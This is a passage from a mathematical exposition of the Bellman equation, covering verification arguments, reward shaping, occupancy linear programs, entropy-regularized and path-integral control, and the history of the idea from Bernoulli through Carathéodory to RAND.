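Take any path, good or bad, and add and subtract the value of each state it visits. Since Vₙ = h, the total reward becomes

J = V₀(s₀) + the sum over all steps of [ r(sₖ, aₖ) + Vₖ₊₁(sₖ₊₁) − Vₖ(sₖ) ]

The intermediate values cancel, leaving the rewards at each step and the final reward. By the Bellman equation, Vₖ(sₖ) is the largest possible value of the first two terms in the bracket, so every bracket is zero or negative. Therefore, no path can earn more than V₀(s₀), and a path whose brackets are all zero earns exactly that. The mathematician Constantin Carathéodory had already used this argument, called the verification argument, in the calculus of variations.

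For the two-step boat, V₀ = −1.6s², V₁ = −1.5s² and V₂ = −s². The brackets simplify to

step 0: −2.5(a + 0.6s)²
step 1: −2(a + 0.5s)²

Starting from 1, the plans compare as follows.

| Plan | First bracket | Second bracket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer by −0.6, then −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Halve the distance each time | −0.025 | 0 | −1.625 |
| Correct everything at once | −0.4 | 0 | −2 |
| Do nothing, then steer optimally | −0.9 | 0 | −2.5 |
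| Do nothing at either step | −0.9 | −0.5 | −3 |

Choosing action 0 at the start lowers the total by 0.9, from −1.6 to −2.5, even if the boat makes no further mistakes. The brackets also distinguish the three stationary ways of steering near the rock, with values of 0 for passing on the right, about −0.4 for passing on the left and about −1.2 for hitting the rock.

The argument doesn't need the exact value function. Any functions Uₖ will do if Uₙ = h, no bracket is positive and the brackets along the chosen path are zero. The previous section showed that the line U₁(s) = 0.24 − 1.2s is wrong at every state except 0.4. If we use it in place of V₁, with U₀(1) = −1.6, the brackets are

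step 0, from state 1: −(a + 0.6)²
step 1: −2(a + 0.5s)² − 1.5(s − 0.4)²

Neither is ever positive, and both are zero on the path 1, 0.4, 0.2, so the wrong function still proves that this path is the best from 1. The proof works because V₁ curves downwards and the line touches it from above. The line's slope is the costate. This is why the path conditions are enough to prove a path optimal when the next state is linear in the state and action and the rewards are smooth and concave.

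### Processes without a last step

With a discount factor and no deadline, the rewards from the first n steps add up to

V(s₀) + the sum of γᵏ[ r(sₖ, aₖ) + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ) ] − γⁿV(sₙ)

The last term vanishes as n grows if γ is below 1 and V is bounded. In the discounted machine problem, a worn machine is worth 15, and the bracket for running it is 2 + 0.8 × 15 − 15 = −1. Running it forever loses 1 at every step before discounting, so the total discounted reward is 15 − 1/(1 − 0.8) = 10, the value we found for that policy earlier.

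Without discounting, the last term may not vanish. In the column of three cells where only the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, every cell has value 1 when γ = 1. If an agent moves up and down forever, the bracket is zero at every step, but the agent never collects the reward. The missing 1 remains in the last term, as the value of the agent's current cell.

### The advantage of an action

Reinforcement learning researchers call the bracket the advantage of an action:

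A(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

When the next state is random, the advantage uses the expected value of V(s′). If V is the best obtainable value, the advantage is never positive, and its size is how much value the agent loses by taking action a once and then behaving optimally.

Many learning algorithms use the value of the current policy instead. The advantage can then be positive, which means the policy could be improved. For example, if the owner never repairs a worn machine, a worn machine is worth 10 and a good one about 21.67. The advantage of a repair is −5 + 0.8 × 21.67 − 10, or about 2.33.

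The same sum gives the owner's gain from always repairing. If the machine starts out worn, the occupancy of "worn, repair" under the new policy is about 2.14. The gain is therefore 2.33 × 2.14 ≈ 5, which raises the value from 10 to 15.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduces the problem to a row of states where each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives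 −1. The agent gains 1 from each pair of steps, so it can do better by going back and forth for ever than by finishing.

The designer makes gains and losses cancel by giving each state a potential Φ(s) and basing the agent's extra reward on changes in that potential. Course slides from Brown University (2024) introduce the idea through loops. Without discounting, the extra rewards around any loop must add up to zero.

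With discounting, the extra reward has to be

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3 and back. If the bonus is just the difference in potential, the agent receives 3 and then −3, whose discounted sum is 3 − 2.7 = 0.3, so going back and forth still gives a net bonus. The correct formula, which includes γ, gives 2.7 and then −3, whose discounted sum is 2.7 − 2.7 = 0.

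Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Over n steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The first term vanishes as n grows if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, and the agent's actions don't affect the second. Every path from s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount.

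Similarly, in mechanics, adding the total time derivative of a function G(x, t) to a Lagrangian changes the action integral by G at the end minus G at the start. Both ends are fixed, so this change is the same for every path, and the stationary paths remain stationary. If an agent with a deadline can choose its final state, as it usually can, the designer must also subtract the final potential from the final reward.

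Klassen gives a proof that uses the Bellman equation. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides turns it into the Bellman equation for the new rewards, with V − Φ as the value function. Putting both changes into the advantage gives

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The advantage of every action is the same as before, so policies that were nearly optimal remain nearly optimal too.

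If the potential is V, the new reward equals the advantage, and the new value function is zero everywhere. The agent can then ignore the future and choose the action with the highest immediate reward. For the boat, the new rewards are −2.5(a + 0.6s)² and −2(a + 0.5s)², with no final reward, so the best action at each step is the one that makes the reward zero. Verifying that a path is optimal is therefore the same calculation as shaping the reward with V.

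Someone who already knew V would not need shaping, but shaping with an estimate of V can still help. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, an agent crosses a grid, receiving a reward of −1 per step, and 20% of its moves go in a random direction. They estimate V as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a state 8 squares away has a potential of −10.

Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner given these extra rewards makes the same updates as a learner that doesn't receive them but starts with value estimates based on the potential. Potential-based shaping therefore has the same effect as giving the learner better initial value estimates.

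No other form of reward change is safe in every environment, but other changes may be harmless in a particular one. For example, cutting the reward for running a worn machine from 2 to 1 leaves repair as the best action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

### Objectives other than sums

The direct proof splits a total into one reward and a remainder, which is possible for some objectives that are not sums. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, keep the rewards fixed and change how the agent combines them. The designer supplies a starting value, a rule that combines a reward with a summary of the later rewards, and a formula that turns the final summary into a score. Their introductory example has three routes:

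| Rewards on the route | Sum | Mean | Largest | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 5 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 and 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose the agent wants the largest single reward, as in a search for the most effective drug. The largest reward on a path is either the first one or the largest of the rest, so without randomness or discounting the Bellman equation becomes

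V(s) = maxₐ max( r(s, a), V(s′) )

On the third route, the value before the last step is 6, and the value at the start is max(0, 6) = 6. The other routes are worth 5 and 4, so the agent takes the third. The direct proof still works because finding a larger reward later cannot reduce the largest reward overall.

The mean is harder to optimize. For any given policy, it can be calculated backwards from the number of rewards and their sum, but choosing the best action backwards can fail. Suppose an agent receives 0 and can then finish with either a single reward of 4 or three rewards of 3. After the 0, the single reward has the higher mean. From the start, however, the three rewards are better, with a mean of 2.25 rather than 2. Tang and colleagues' optimality equation doesn't cover this case because they define an optimal policy as one that is best from every state, and no such policy exists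 here.

Another problem is that, when rewards are random, the expected value of the largest reward can differ from the largest expected reward. If an agent receives 5 and then, with equal probability, 0 or 10, the first is ½ × 5 + ½ × 10 = 7.5 and the second is 5. Tang and colleagues say that either quantity can be a useful objective, and suggest learning the whole distribution of outcomes to maximise the first. Another solution is to include the largest reward so far, m, in the state and replace each new reward r with max(m, r) − m. These replacement rewards can be summed as usual, and their total is the increase in m.

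Their experiments show how much the choice of objective affects behaviour. In a moon-landing simulation, maximising the discounted sum produced a smooth descent, while maximising the largest reward led to aggressive thrusting and a higher risk of crashing. An agent that maximised the sum minus the variance stayed in the air until the simulation ended, because landing or crashing would have brought a large positive or negative reward and therefore a high variance. A one-legged robot trained to maximise its smallest reward learned to stand still.

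They also trained an agent to divide money between 11 sectors of the US stock market. The objective was the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return divided by the standard deviation of returns. In tests on later years, their method averaged 1.12, compared with 0.48 and 0.29 for two methods that convert the objective into ordinary rewards. This is encouraging, but the standard deviation of each method's results was larger than the gap between the top two averages.

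Some objectives cannot be computed from a fixed-size summary of past rewards. To maximize the median reward, for example, an agent would have to remember every past reward, because later rewards can make almost any earlier one the median.

### Three conditions for a Bellman equation

Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, ask what the dynamics, the return and the treatment of uncertainty must have in common for a Bellman equation to exist. They give three conditions:

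- **Dynamics.** The probabilities of the next state depend on the past only through a summary that the agent can update at each step.
- **Return.** The return combines one contribution from each step, using an operation such as addition or the maximum. Each contribution depends on the past only through a summary of the same kind.
- **Aggregation.** The rule that turns an uncertain return into a single number gives the same answer whether the agent applies it all at once or in stages. The agent can also set aside a contribution that is already certain and combine it with the result afterwards.

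The expected sum of rewards satisfies all three conditions. Together, they give a recursion for the value of any policy that depends on the past only through the two summaries.

For the optimality equation, Rosas and colleagues also require monotonicity, meaning that improving a continuation never makes the whole worse. Their proof generalises the direct argument that no policy can beat the best first action followed by the best continuations, and that some policy achieves this. They state part of the monotonicity requirement with a strict inequality, which would exclude the maximum, but the proof also works with a non-strict one.

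Backward calculation failed earlier with the variance penalty because the penalized score isn't monotonic. Raising one of the two possible totals from 1 to 2 lowered the score.

The aggregation condition also limits which kinds of caution have a simple recursion. An agent with a square-root utility, for example, can't value a gamble without knowing what it has already received, as we saw earlier. Apart from the ordinary expected value, the only utilities that avoid this are exponential ones, which value an uncertain return Z at

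(1/β) log E[exp(βZ)]

A negative β makes the agent cautious. With β = −0.1, an even chance of 16 or nothing is worth about 5.09 to the agent, however much it already has. Without discounting, the Bellman equation is

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + (1/β) log E[exp(βV(s′))] }

Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward cannot, in general, express an exponential utility, so a goal can have a Bellman equation without satisfying the reward hypothesis.

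When a condition fails, Rosas and colleagues recommend either adding information to the state or changing the return or the probabilities. Which repair works depends on the problem:

| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| The agent can't observe everything that affects the next state | Add its beliefs about the hidden facts to the state |
| The reward for coffee depends on an earlier request | Add the outstanding request to the state |
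| An investor wants the highest geometric mean of final wealth | Use the logarithm of each year's growth factor as the reward |
| An agent wants the best average over the worst half of outcomes | Give those outcomes all the probability |

The third repair works because wealth is a product of growth factors, and the logarithm of a product is a sum.

The last repair is harder to use. Suppose a first coin toss determines whether a second one pays 0 or 10, or 4 or 6. The four outcomes are equally likely, and the worst two, 0 and 4, average 2. Working in stages gives 0 instead, because the worst halves of the two possible second tosses are 0 and 4, and the worst half of those is 0. Doubling the probabilities of 0 and 4 and ignoring 6 and 10 restores the answer of 2, and ordinary expected values then work in stages. But the right probabilities depend on which outcomes are worst, and this can change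 with the policy, so the agent needs to know the distribution of returns before it can use the recursion meant to simplify the problem.

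## Random transitions

Guo and Schölkopf extend their derivation to random transitions in one sentence, which begins "It is not hard to see". The resulting equation is correct, but with random transitions the agent no longer has a single path to vary.

### Fixed sequences and policies

Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to an agent and asks the agent to name the result. A correct answer earns 1. An agent that has to fix its sequence of actions in advance earns 0.5 on average. An agent with a policy can look at the coin before answering, so the best policy earns 1.

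Blumenthal and colleagues also specify that a policy's actions in a random process may depend on the observed state but not on future noise. The table gives the best expected reward under three rules, for a guess made after the toss and one made before it.

| What the guess can depend on | Guess after the toss | Guess before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What the agent has seen | 1 | 0.5 |
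| Every toss, including future ones | 1 | 1 |

The Bellman equation describes the middle row. If we vary a list of actions fixed in advance and average the total reward, we get the top row. If we find the best path separately for each way the coin might land and then average, we get the bottom row, which wrongly assumes the agent knows in advance how the coin will land.

The multiplier conditions also differ between a policy and a fixed action sequence. Suppose a gust moves the two-step boat by 0.4 during its first step, with equal probability in either direction. The best first action is still −0.6, which now leaves the boat at 0 or 0.8. The best policy then steers by 0 or −0.4 respectively, for an expected total of −1.84, while the best fixed sequence steers by −0.2 in both cases, for an expected total of −1.92. The policy's second action is half the final costate in each case, whereas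 the fixed sequence's is half the average of the two possible final costates.

So we can keep the multipliers and give each outcome its own costates. But 20 gusts of this kind produce about a million paths, and the method still requires smooth rewards and transitions.

### Varying distributions instead of paths

When transitions are random, the distribution over states at one step, together with the policy, still determines the distribution at the next step exactly, just as a coin toss has known probabilities even though its result is uncertain. The distribution therefore follows a deterministic path, and we can vary that path.

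For a discounted process without a deadline, occupancies combine all the steps. Let d(s, a) be the occupancy of action a in state s, and let μ(s) be the probability of starting in s. Every state must satisfy

Σₐ d(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ p(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

where the last sum covers every state s′ and action a′ that could come just before s. The left side counts visits to s, and the right side counts starts in s plus discounted arrivals from elsewhere. The agent maximises Σ d(s, a) r(s, a), with no occupancy below zero. Dividing d(s, a) by the total occupancy of s gives the probability with which the policy chooses a there.

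The objective and constraints are linear in d, so this is a linear program. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) traces it to Alan Manne's 1960 work and uses a version for processes with a deadline, which has a separate set of occupancies for each step.

To form the Lagrange function, we attach a multiplier V(s) to each state's constraint, without assuming yet that it has anything to do with the value function:

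ℒ = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) + Σₛ V(s) [ μ(s) + γ Σ p(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′) − Σₐ d(s, a) ]

Collecting the terms that contain the same occupancy gives

ℒ = Σ μ(s) V(s) + Σ d(s, a) [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) − V(s) ]

Taking action a in state s contributes to the arrivals at each possible next state in proportion to the probability of moving there. Each arrival is weighted by that state's multiplier, so summing over the possible next states gives the expected value of the next state.

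The bracket is the derivative of ℒ with respect to d(s, a). If the occupancy is positive, the bracket must be zero, because otherwise a small change in one direction would increase ℒ. If the occupancy is zero, it can only go up, so the bracket must be zero or negative. Hence V(s) is at least r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) for every action, and the two are equal for every action the agent uses. An agent that visits s uses at least one action there, so

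V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

This is the Bellman optimality equation with random transitions. *A Note on Optimization Formulations of Markov Decision Processes* (Ying and Zhu, 2020) gives essentially this proof, but one of its inequalities points the wrong way.

The derivation avoids two problems that affected single paths. Occupancies can change by arbitrarily small amounts even when states and actions can't, so it applies to the machine problem and, in principle, to chess. It also needs no assumption about curvature. For any permitted occupancies and any V, Guo and Laurière prove the finite-horizon counterpart of

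Σ μ(s) V(s) − Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) = − Σ d(s, a) [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) − V(s) ]

This is the verification argument of the previous section, averaged over random paths. A policy is optimal if no bracket is positive and every bracket is zero wherever the policy's occupancy is positive.

When the states are continuous, integrals replace the sums. *A Measure-Theoretic Formulation of Behavioral Systems* (2026) proves the corresponding result in that setting and describes the link between occupancies and Bellman's recursion as classical.

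### A worked example

An agent has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. "Stay" pays 1 and leaves the agent where it is. "Try" pays 2, but ends the task half the time. Let x and y be the occupancies of "stay" and "try". The agent starts in its only working state, so

x + y = 1 + 0.9x + 0.45y, or 0.1x + 0.55y = 1

Always staying gives x = 10 and a total reward of 10. Always trying gives y ≈ 1.82 and a total of about 3.64. Substituting x = 10 − 5.5y into the total, x + 2y, gives 10 − 3.5y, so the best choice is y = 0.

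The multiplier gives the same answer. With V = 10, the brackets are

stay: 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0
try: 2 + 0.45 × 10 − 10 = −3.5

So "stay" has an occupancy of 10 and a bracket of zero, while "try" has an occupancy of 0 and is worth only 6.5. A multiplier of 3.64, the value of always trying, would fail because it would make the bracket for "stay" about 0.64.

The total reward is linear in the occupancies but not in the policy. An agent that tosses a coin at every step to choose between the actions earns about 4.62, less than the 6.82 average of the two deterministic policies. It can earn 6.82 on average by tossing the coin once at the start and keeping to the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the possible occupancies as a shape whose corners are the deterministic policies. A linear objective always has a maximum at a corner, so some deterministic policy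 is optimal.

The best policy in this example is not a stationary point of the total, because increasing the occupancy of "try" changes the total at a rate of −3.5. The policy is optimal only because that occupancy can't go below zero. The linear program therefore yields the Bellman equation from optimality conditions that include inequalities, which is different from the claim that learning searches for stationary paths.

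### Why the multiplier is now V

On a single path, the constraint was the rule for the next state, which fixes where the agent is. Its multiplier measured the effect of moving the agent slightly, so it was the slope of V. Here the constraint on occupancies fixes how often the agent is in a state, so its multiplier measures the effect of one more visit, which is V itself. In the example, raising the number of starts from 1 to 1.1 raises the total from 10 to 11, or 10 per additional start. Economists call such a multiplier a shadow price.

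We can recover the slope of V by moving a visit from one state to a neighbouring one. For the boat, moving the visit at step 1 from 0.4 to 0.41 lowers the total by about 0.012, which gives a slope of about −1.2 per unit of distance. This slope is the costate. Unlike the costate, the multipliers on occupancies also determine the level of V in every state the agent visits.

### States the agent never visits

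If the agent never visits a state, all of that state's occupancies are zero. The conditions then require its multiplier to be at least the best obtainable value, but do not require the two to be equal.

Change the example so that an unlucky try leads to a bonus room instead of ending the task. There, the agent can collect 3 or leave with nothing, and either choice ends the task. "Stay" remains the best first action, so the agent never enters the room. The room's multiplier U has to be at least 3. It must also be low enough that trying is no better than staying:

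2 + 0.45 × 10 + 0.45U ≤ 10, so U ≤ 7.78

Any number from 3 to 7.78 satisfies the optimality conditions, but the Bellman equation requires exactly 3. The optimality conditions also leave the policy in the room undetermined. Guo and Laurière point out that a policy can be optimal for a given start and do anything in states it never reaches. An agent that would refuse the reward of 3 does as well as one that would collect it, unless something unexpected puts the agent in the room. The same gap appears when a linear program evaluates a given policy. *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* (2020) notes that its version of the program fixes the values only for states and actions that the policy can reach.

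Ying and Zhu avoid the problem by giving every state a positive starting weight. If the agent starts in the room with probability 0.01, the room's occupancy is at least 0.01 and its multiplier has to be 3. The added weight doesn't distort the solution, because the Bellman equation doesn't contain the starting weights, and in a discounted problem with finitely many states some policy is optimal from every state at once.

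### Adding entropy

Another way to obtain a recursion for random transitions is to reward the agent for keeping its choices varied. The entropy of a policy in a state is

−Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in s. It is zero when the agent is certain to choose one action, and largest when all actions are equally likely. Suppose the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of its reward plus α times the entropy at each step, where α is a positive number called the temperature. Researchers often add such a term to encourage exploration.

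In the linear program, this subtracts α Σ d(s, a) log π(a | s) from the objective. The derivative of the new term with respect to d(s, a) is −α log π(a | s), because the remaining pieces cancel. This derivative grows without limit as the probability of an action approaches zero, so the agent gives every action some chance in any state it visits. No occupancy is stuck at its limit, and every derivative is zero:

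r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) − V(s) − α log π(a | s) = 0

With entropy, then, the best policy really is a stationary point. Solving for the policy gives

π(a | s) = exp{ [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) − V(s)] / α }

These probabilities must add up to 1, which gives the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp{ [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)] / α }

Ying and Zhu derive this equation with α = 1. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) derives a similar equation for long-run average reward, also by adding entropy to the linear program.

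The equation approaches the ordinary Bellman equation as α approaches zero. With m actions, the sum of exponentials is at least its largest term and at most m times that term, so the right side lies between the ordinary maximum and that maximum plus α log m. For two actions worth 1 and 0, the results are as follows.

| α | Soft value | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
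| 0.5 | 1.063 | 0.881 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.99995 |

At α = 1, the soft value is larger than either action's value because it adds about 0.582 for entropy to the expected reward of 0.731.

The usual bound on the reward the agent gives up for this variety is proportional to α, but *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that the loss shrinks much faster, exponentially in 1/α. In the example with "stay" and "try", an agent with α = 1 chooses "try" about 2.6% of the time and earns 9.18 instead of 10. With α = 0.5, it chooses "try" 0.09% of the time and earns 9.97. With α = 0.1, the loss is less than a trillionth.

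Müller and Cayci also show that when there are several optimal policies, the agent approaches the one with the most entropy. In the three-step machine problem, running and repairing a worn machine were equally good at step 1, so the owner would choose each with a probability close to one half.

### Weighing all paths

The soft policy also assigns a probability to each complete path. Take a process with a deadline and no randomness or discounting, and multiply the action probabilities along a path. The exponents add up and the intermediate values cancel, as they did in the verification argument, leaving

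probability of a path = exp{ [J − V₀(s₀)] / α }

where J is the path's total reward. So instead of searching for one best path, we can weigh every possible path by exp(J/α). Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, starts from these weights and treats planning as the problem of inferring which actions an agent took, given that it did well. At α = 0.1, a path whose total is higher by 1 is about 22,000 times as likely.

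In physics, too, a single path emerges from a sum over paths. In quantum mechanics, every path of a particle contributes a wave. These waves all have the same size, and each has phase S/ħ, where S is the path's action integral and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. When S is large compared with ħ, the waves cancel except near stationary paths, as light waves do.

The weights exp(J/α) are positive, so they can't cancel. A small α selects the path with the largest total, whereas a small ħ selects every stationary path, including saddles. This removes the difficulty with the boat and the rock, where three actions were stationary. At α = 0.1, passing on the right has about 55 times the weight of passing on the left, and at α = 0.01 the ratio is more than 10¹⁷. Hitting the rock has less weight than either.

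### Luck that looks like a choice

With random transitions, the obvious extension is to weigh each path by its probability multiplied by exp(J/α). Levine shows that this produces the wrong recursion. The value of an action becomes

r(s, a) + α log E[ exp(V(s′)/α) ]

with the average inside the logarithm. Suppose α = 1 and the agent can take either a guaranteed 5 or a free lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1. The ticket is worth 1 on average. But its winning path has a weight of 0.1 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2,203, compared with e⁵ ≈ 148 for the guaranteed 5. The formula values the ticket at about 7.7, and the agent takes it 94% of the time.

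The weighting favours paths with high totals, whether those totals come from the agent's choices or from chance. Among the weighted paths that include the ticket, 99.96% win, as though the agent had chosen the winning number as well as the ticket. Lowering α makes this worse. At α = 0.1 the ticket is worth about 9.8, and as α approaches zero its value approaches 10, the best possible outcome. The limit therefore gives the bottom row of the coin table rather than the Bellman equation.

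The formula is the exponential utility from the previous section with β = 1/α, which makes the agent seek risk. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) points out that the full recursion is similar but not identical to the one for risk-seeking control, and that the weighting gives the right answer when nothing is random.

Levine's correction holds the transition probabilities fixed and varies only the policy, as the derivation with occupancies already did. The soft Bellman equation then contains E V(s′), so the ticket is worth 1 and the agent takes it less than 2% of the time.

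### Path-integral control

In one class of problems, weighing lucky paths more heavily is legitimate, because the agent can buy the luck. Blumenthal and colleagues describe a state that changes at the rate f(x) + u plus random noise of strength ε, where u is the agent's push. The reward per unit of time is

r(x) − u²/(2ε)

Pushing makes some paths more likely than they would be by chance. In this class, the expected cost of the pushes exactly equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of paths with pushing and the one without, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. So the agent pays for every change it makes to the odds. The value function is then

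V(x) = log E₀[ exp(future reward, leaving out the cost of pushing) ]

where E₀ averages over the paths that the state would follow with no pushing at all. The best push is ε times the slope of V.

Kappen (2005), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, showed that writing V as a logarithm in this way makes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation linear. When f is zero, the linear equation is the Schrödinger equation with imaginary time. A computer can estimate V by simulating many random paths forwards and averaging their weights, without storing a value for every state. But if the noise is weak and the goal is far away, very few of the simulated paths reach the goal, and the estimate depends on those few. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces the method from 1960s attempts to derive quantum mechanics from random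 motion to its later use in robots.

As the noise vanishes, Kappen's method recovers Pontryagin's conditions for a single path. Stronger noise can change the best behaviour completely. Suppose a drifting boat has to finish exactly one unit to the left or to the right of a rock, with as little steering effort as possible. With a time τ left and the boat at position x, the formula gives a steering speed of

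u = [ tanh(x/(ετ)) − x ] / τ

where tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 as its argument goes from large negative to large positive values. Without noise, a boat at x = 0.5 with two units of time left would head straight for the right-hand finish at a speed of 0.25. With ε = 1, it steers back towards the middle at a speed of about 0.13, because the noise may yet carry it to the other side and any effort spent on choosing now could be wasted. With half a unit of time left, the same boat steers right at about 0.52.

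The best policy changes when ετ falls below 1. Until then, it is to stay near the middle and let the gusts determine the direction, which no fixed sequence of actions can do. In *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, Kappen compares noise to temperature and calls this kind of switch symmetry breaking, the physics term for what happens when a cooling magnet settles on one direction.

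## The calculus of variations and the origins of dynamic programming

Every derivation of the Bellman equation relies on the idea that the rest of a best path after its first step must also be a best path. A version of this idea dates from 1697, when mathematicians were looking for the curve along which an object slides fastest between two points.

### Pieces of the fastest curve

In June 1696, Johann Bernoulli challenged other mathematicians to find the curve along which a body slides under its own weight from one point to a lower one in the least time. As Sussmann and Willems recount in *300 Years of Optimal Control* (1997), Newton, Leibniz and Johann's elder brother Jacob all sent solutions.

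Johann treated the body as a ray of light. A body that has fallen a height y moves at speed √(2gy), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. He divided the space into thin horizontal layers and applied Snell's law at each boundary. The law implies that sin θ/√y is constant along the curve, where θ is the curve's angle to the vertical. This gives a cycloid, the curve traced by a point on the rim of a rolling wheel.

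Jacob instead considered two points, C and D, on the fastest curve from A to B. He argued that the piece from C to D must be the fastest way between them for a body that started falling at A. If another piece were faster, replacing the original with it would give a faster curve from A to B, which is impossible.

The argument assumes that the total time is a sum and that changing one piece of the path does not affect the time spent on the others. The second assumption holds because the body's speed at D depends only on how far it has fallen. With friction, a quicker route from C to D might leave the body moving more slowly at D, and it could then lose more time on the way to B than it had saved. To repair the argument, we would have to include the speed in the state. The Bellman equation also requires that the total be a sum and that the state include everything about the past that affects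 the rest of that sum.

Pesch (2012), in *Carathéodory on the Road to the Maximum Principle*, traces Bellman's principle of optimality to this passage. But Jacob used the principle to find one curve, by taking C and D very close together, and did not assign a least time to every point from which a body might start.

### Hamilton and Jacobi

In the 1830s, William Rowan Hamilton and Carl Jacobi studied how the total along a path depends on where the path ends. Let S(x, t) be the action integral along the actual path from a fixed start to position x at time t. In the derivation of the Euler–Lagrange equation, the end terms disappeared because both ends were fixed. If the final position can move, one end term remains, and it gives

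∂S/∂x = ∂L/∂ẋ = p

where p is the momentum. Along a single path, S grows at the rate L, so L = ∂S/∂t + pẋ. Since H = pẋ − L, this becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi equation:

∂S/∂t + H(x, ∂S/∂x) = 0

For example, a free particle that leaves position 0 at time 0 and reaches x at time t has speed x/t, so S = mx²/2t. The slope of S with respect to x is mx/t, which is the momentum. The slope with respect to t is −mx²/2t², which is minus the kinetic energy, so the equation holds.

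The web page *The communities of sequential decision problems* credits Hamilton and Jacobi with the same recursive equation that Bellman later developed, which is true only in a limited sense. Their equation is for continuous time without chance, and it contains no maximum because a particle has no choices to compare. It also holds when the path is merely stationary.

### Carathéodory's equation

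Constantin Carathéodory, a Greek mathematician who worked mainly in Germany, put the choice into the equation. He wanted a condition that would prove a curve to be the best, and he began by changing the Lagrangian. For any smooth function S(t, x), not necessarily Hamilton's, let

L* = L − ∂S/∂t − (∂S/∂x)x′

where x′ is the direction of the curve, or its velocity if t is time. The subtracted terms are the total derivative of S along the curve. As with reward shaping, subtracting them changes the total of every curve between the same ends by the same amount, so the best curve stays the best.

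Carathéodory then looked for an S that makes the smallest value of L* zero at every point. By the verification argument, a curve that always takes the minimising direction is then the best. As Pesch shows, the requirement on S amounts to

∂S/∂t = min over x′ of [ L(t, x, x′) − (∂S/∂x)x′ ]

To compare this with the Bellman equation, let the agent choose its velocity a = x′ and receive the reward r = −L. Writing V for S and changing the signs gives

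∂V/∂t + maxₐ [ r + (∂V/∂x)a ] = 0

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for an agent that chooses its velocity, so S is the value function, up to a constant.

For the boat in continuous time, L = x² + x′² and V = −x². With S = −x²,

L* = x² + x′² + 2xx′ = (x + x′)²

The minimum is zero when x′ = −x, which is the steering rule we found before.

The equation with the minimum comes from Carathéodory's 1935 book, but Pesch finds the corresponding equations for the slopes of S in a paper from 1926. The book also covers curves that must satisfy a further differential equation, for which the minimum is over the permitted directions only. Carathéodory's theorem compares the chosen direction only with nearby ones, whereas the maximum in Bellman's equation is over every permitted action.

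### Hestenes and Isaacs at RAND

Around 1950, three mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation founded to serve the US Air Force, approached the same equations from different problems. *The Cold War and the Maximum Principle of Optimal Control* (Pesch and Plail, 2012) describes the mathematicians' work and later regrets.

In a 1950 memorandum, Magnus Hestenes studied how an aircraft could reach a given position and velocity in the least time. He separated the aircraft's state (its position, velocity and weight) from the pilot's controls (the angle of attack and the bank angle). He found that the best controls maximise the control Hamiltonian at each moment. His proof used a classical condition due to Karl Weierstrass and assumed that the controls could always vary slightly in either direction, so it did not cover a control at its limit, such as a fully open throttle.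 Hestenes did not publish the results in a journal until about 15 years later.

Rufus Isaacs studied pursuit, in which one player tries to catch another. Let V(s) be the time until capture from state s if both play as well as possible. What Isaacs called the tenet of transition relates the value of a position to the values of those that can follow it. In continuous time, it gives

max over the evader's choice, min over the pursuer's choice, of [ 1 + (∂V/∂s)f ] = 0

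where f is the rate of change of the state. On a straight road, a pursuer with speed 2 catches an evader with speed 1 after a time equal to the initial gap, so V = s. The gap changes at a rate of 1 − 2 = −1, and the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0.

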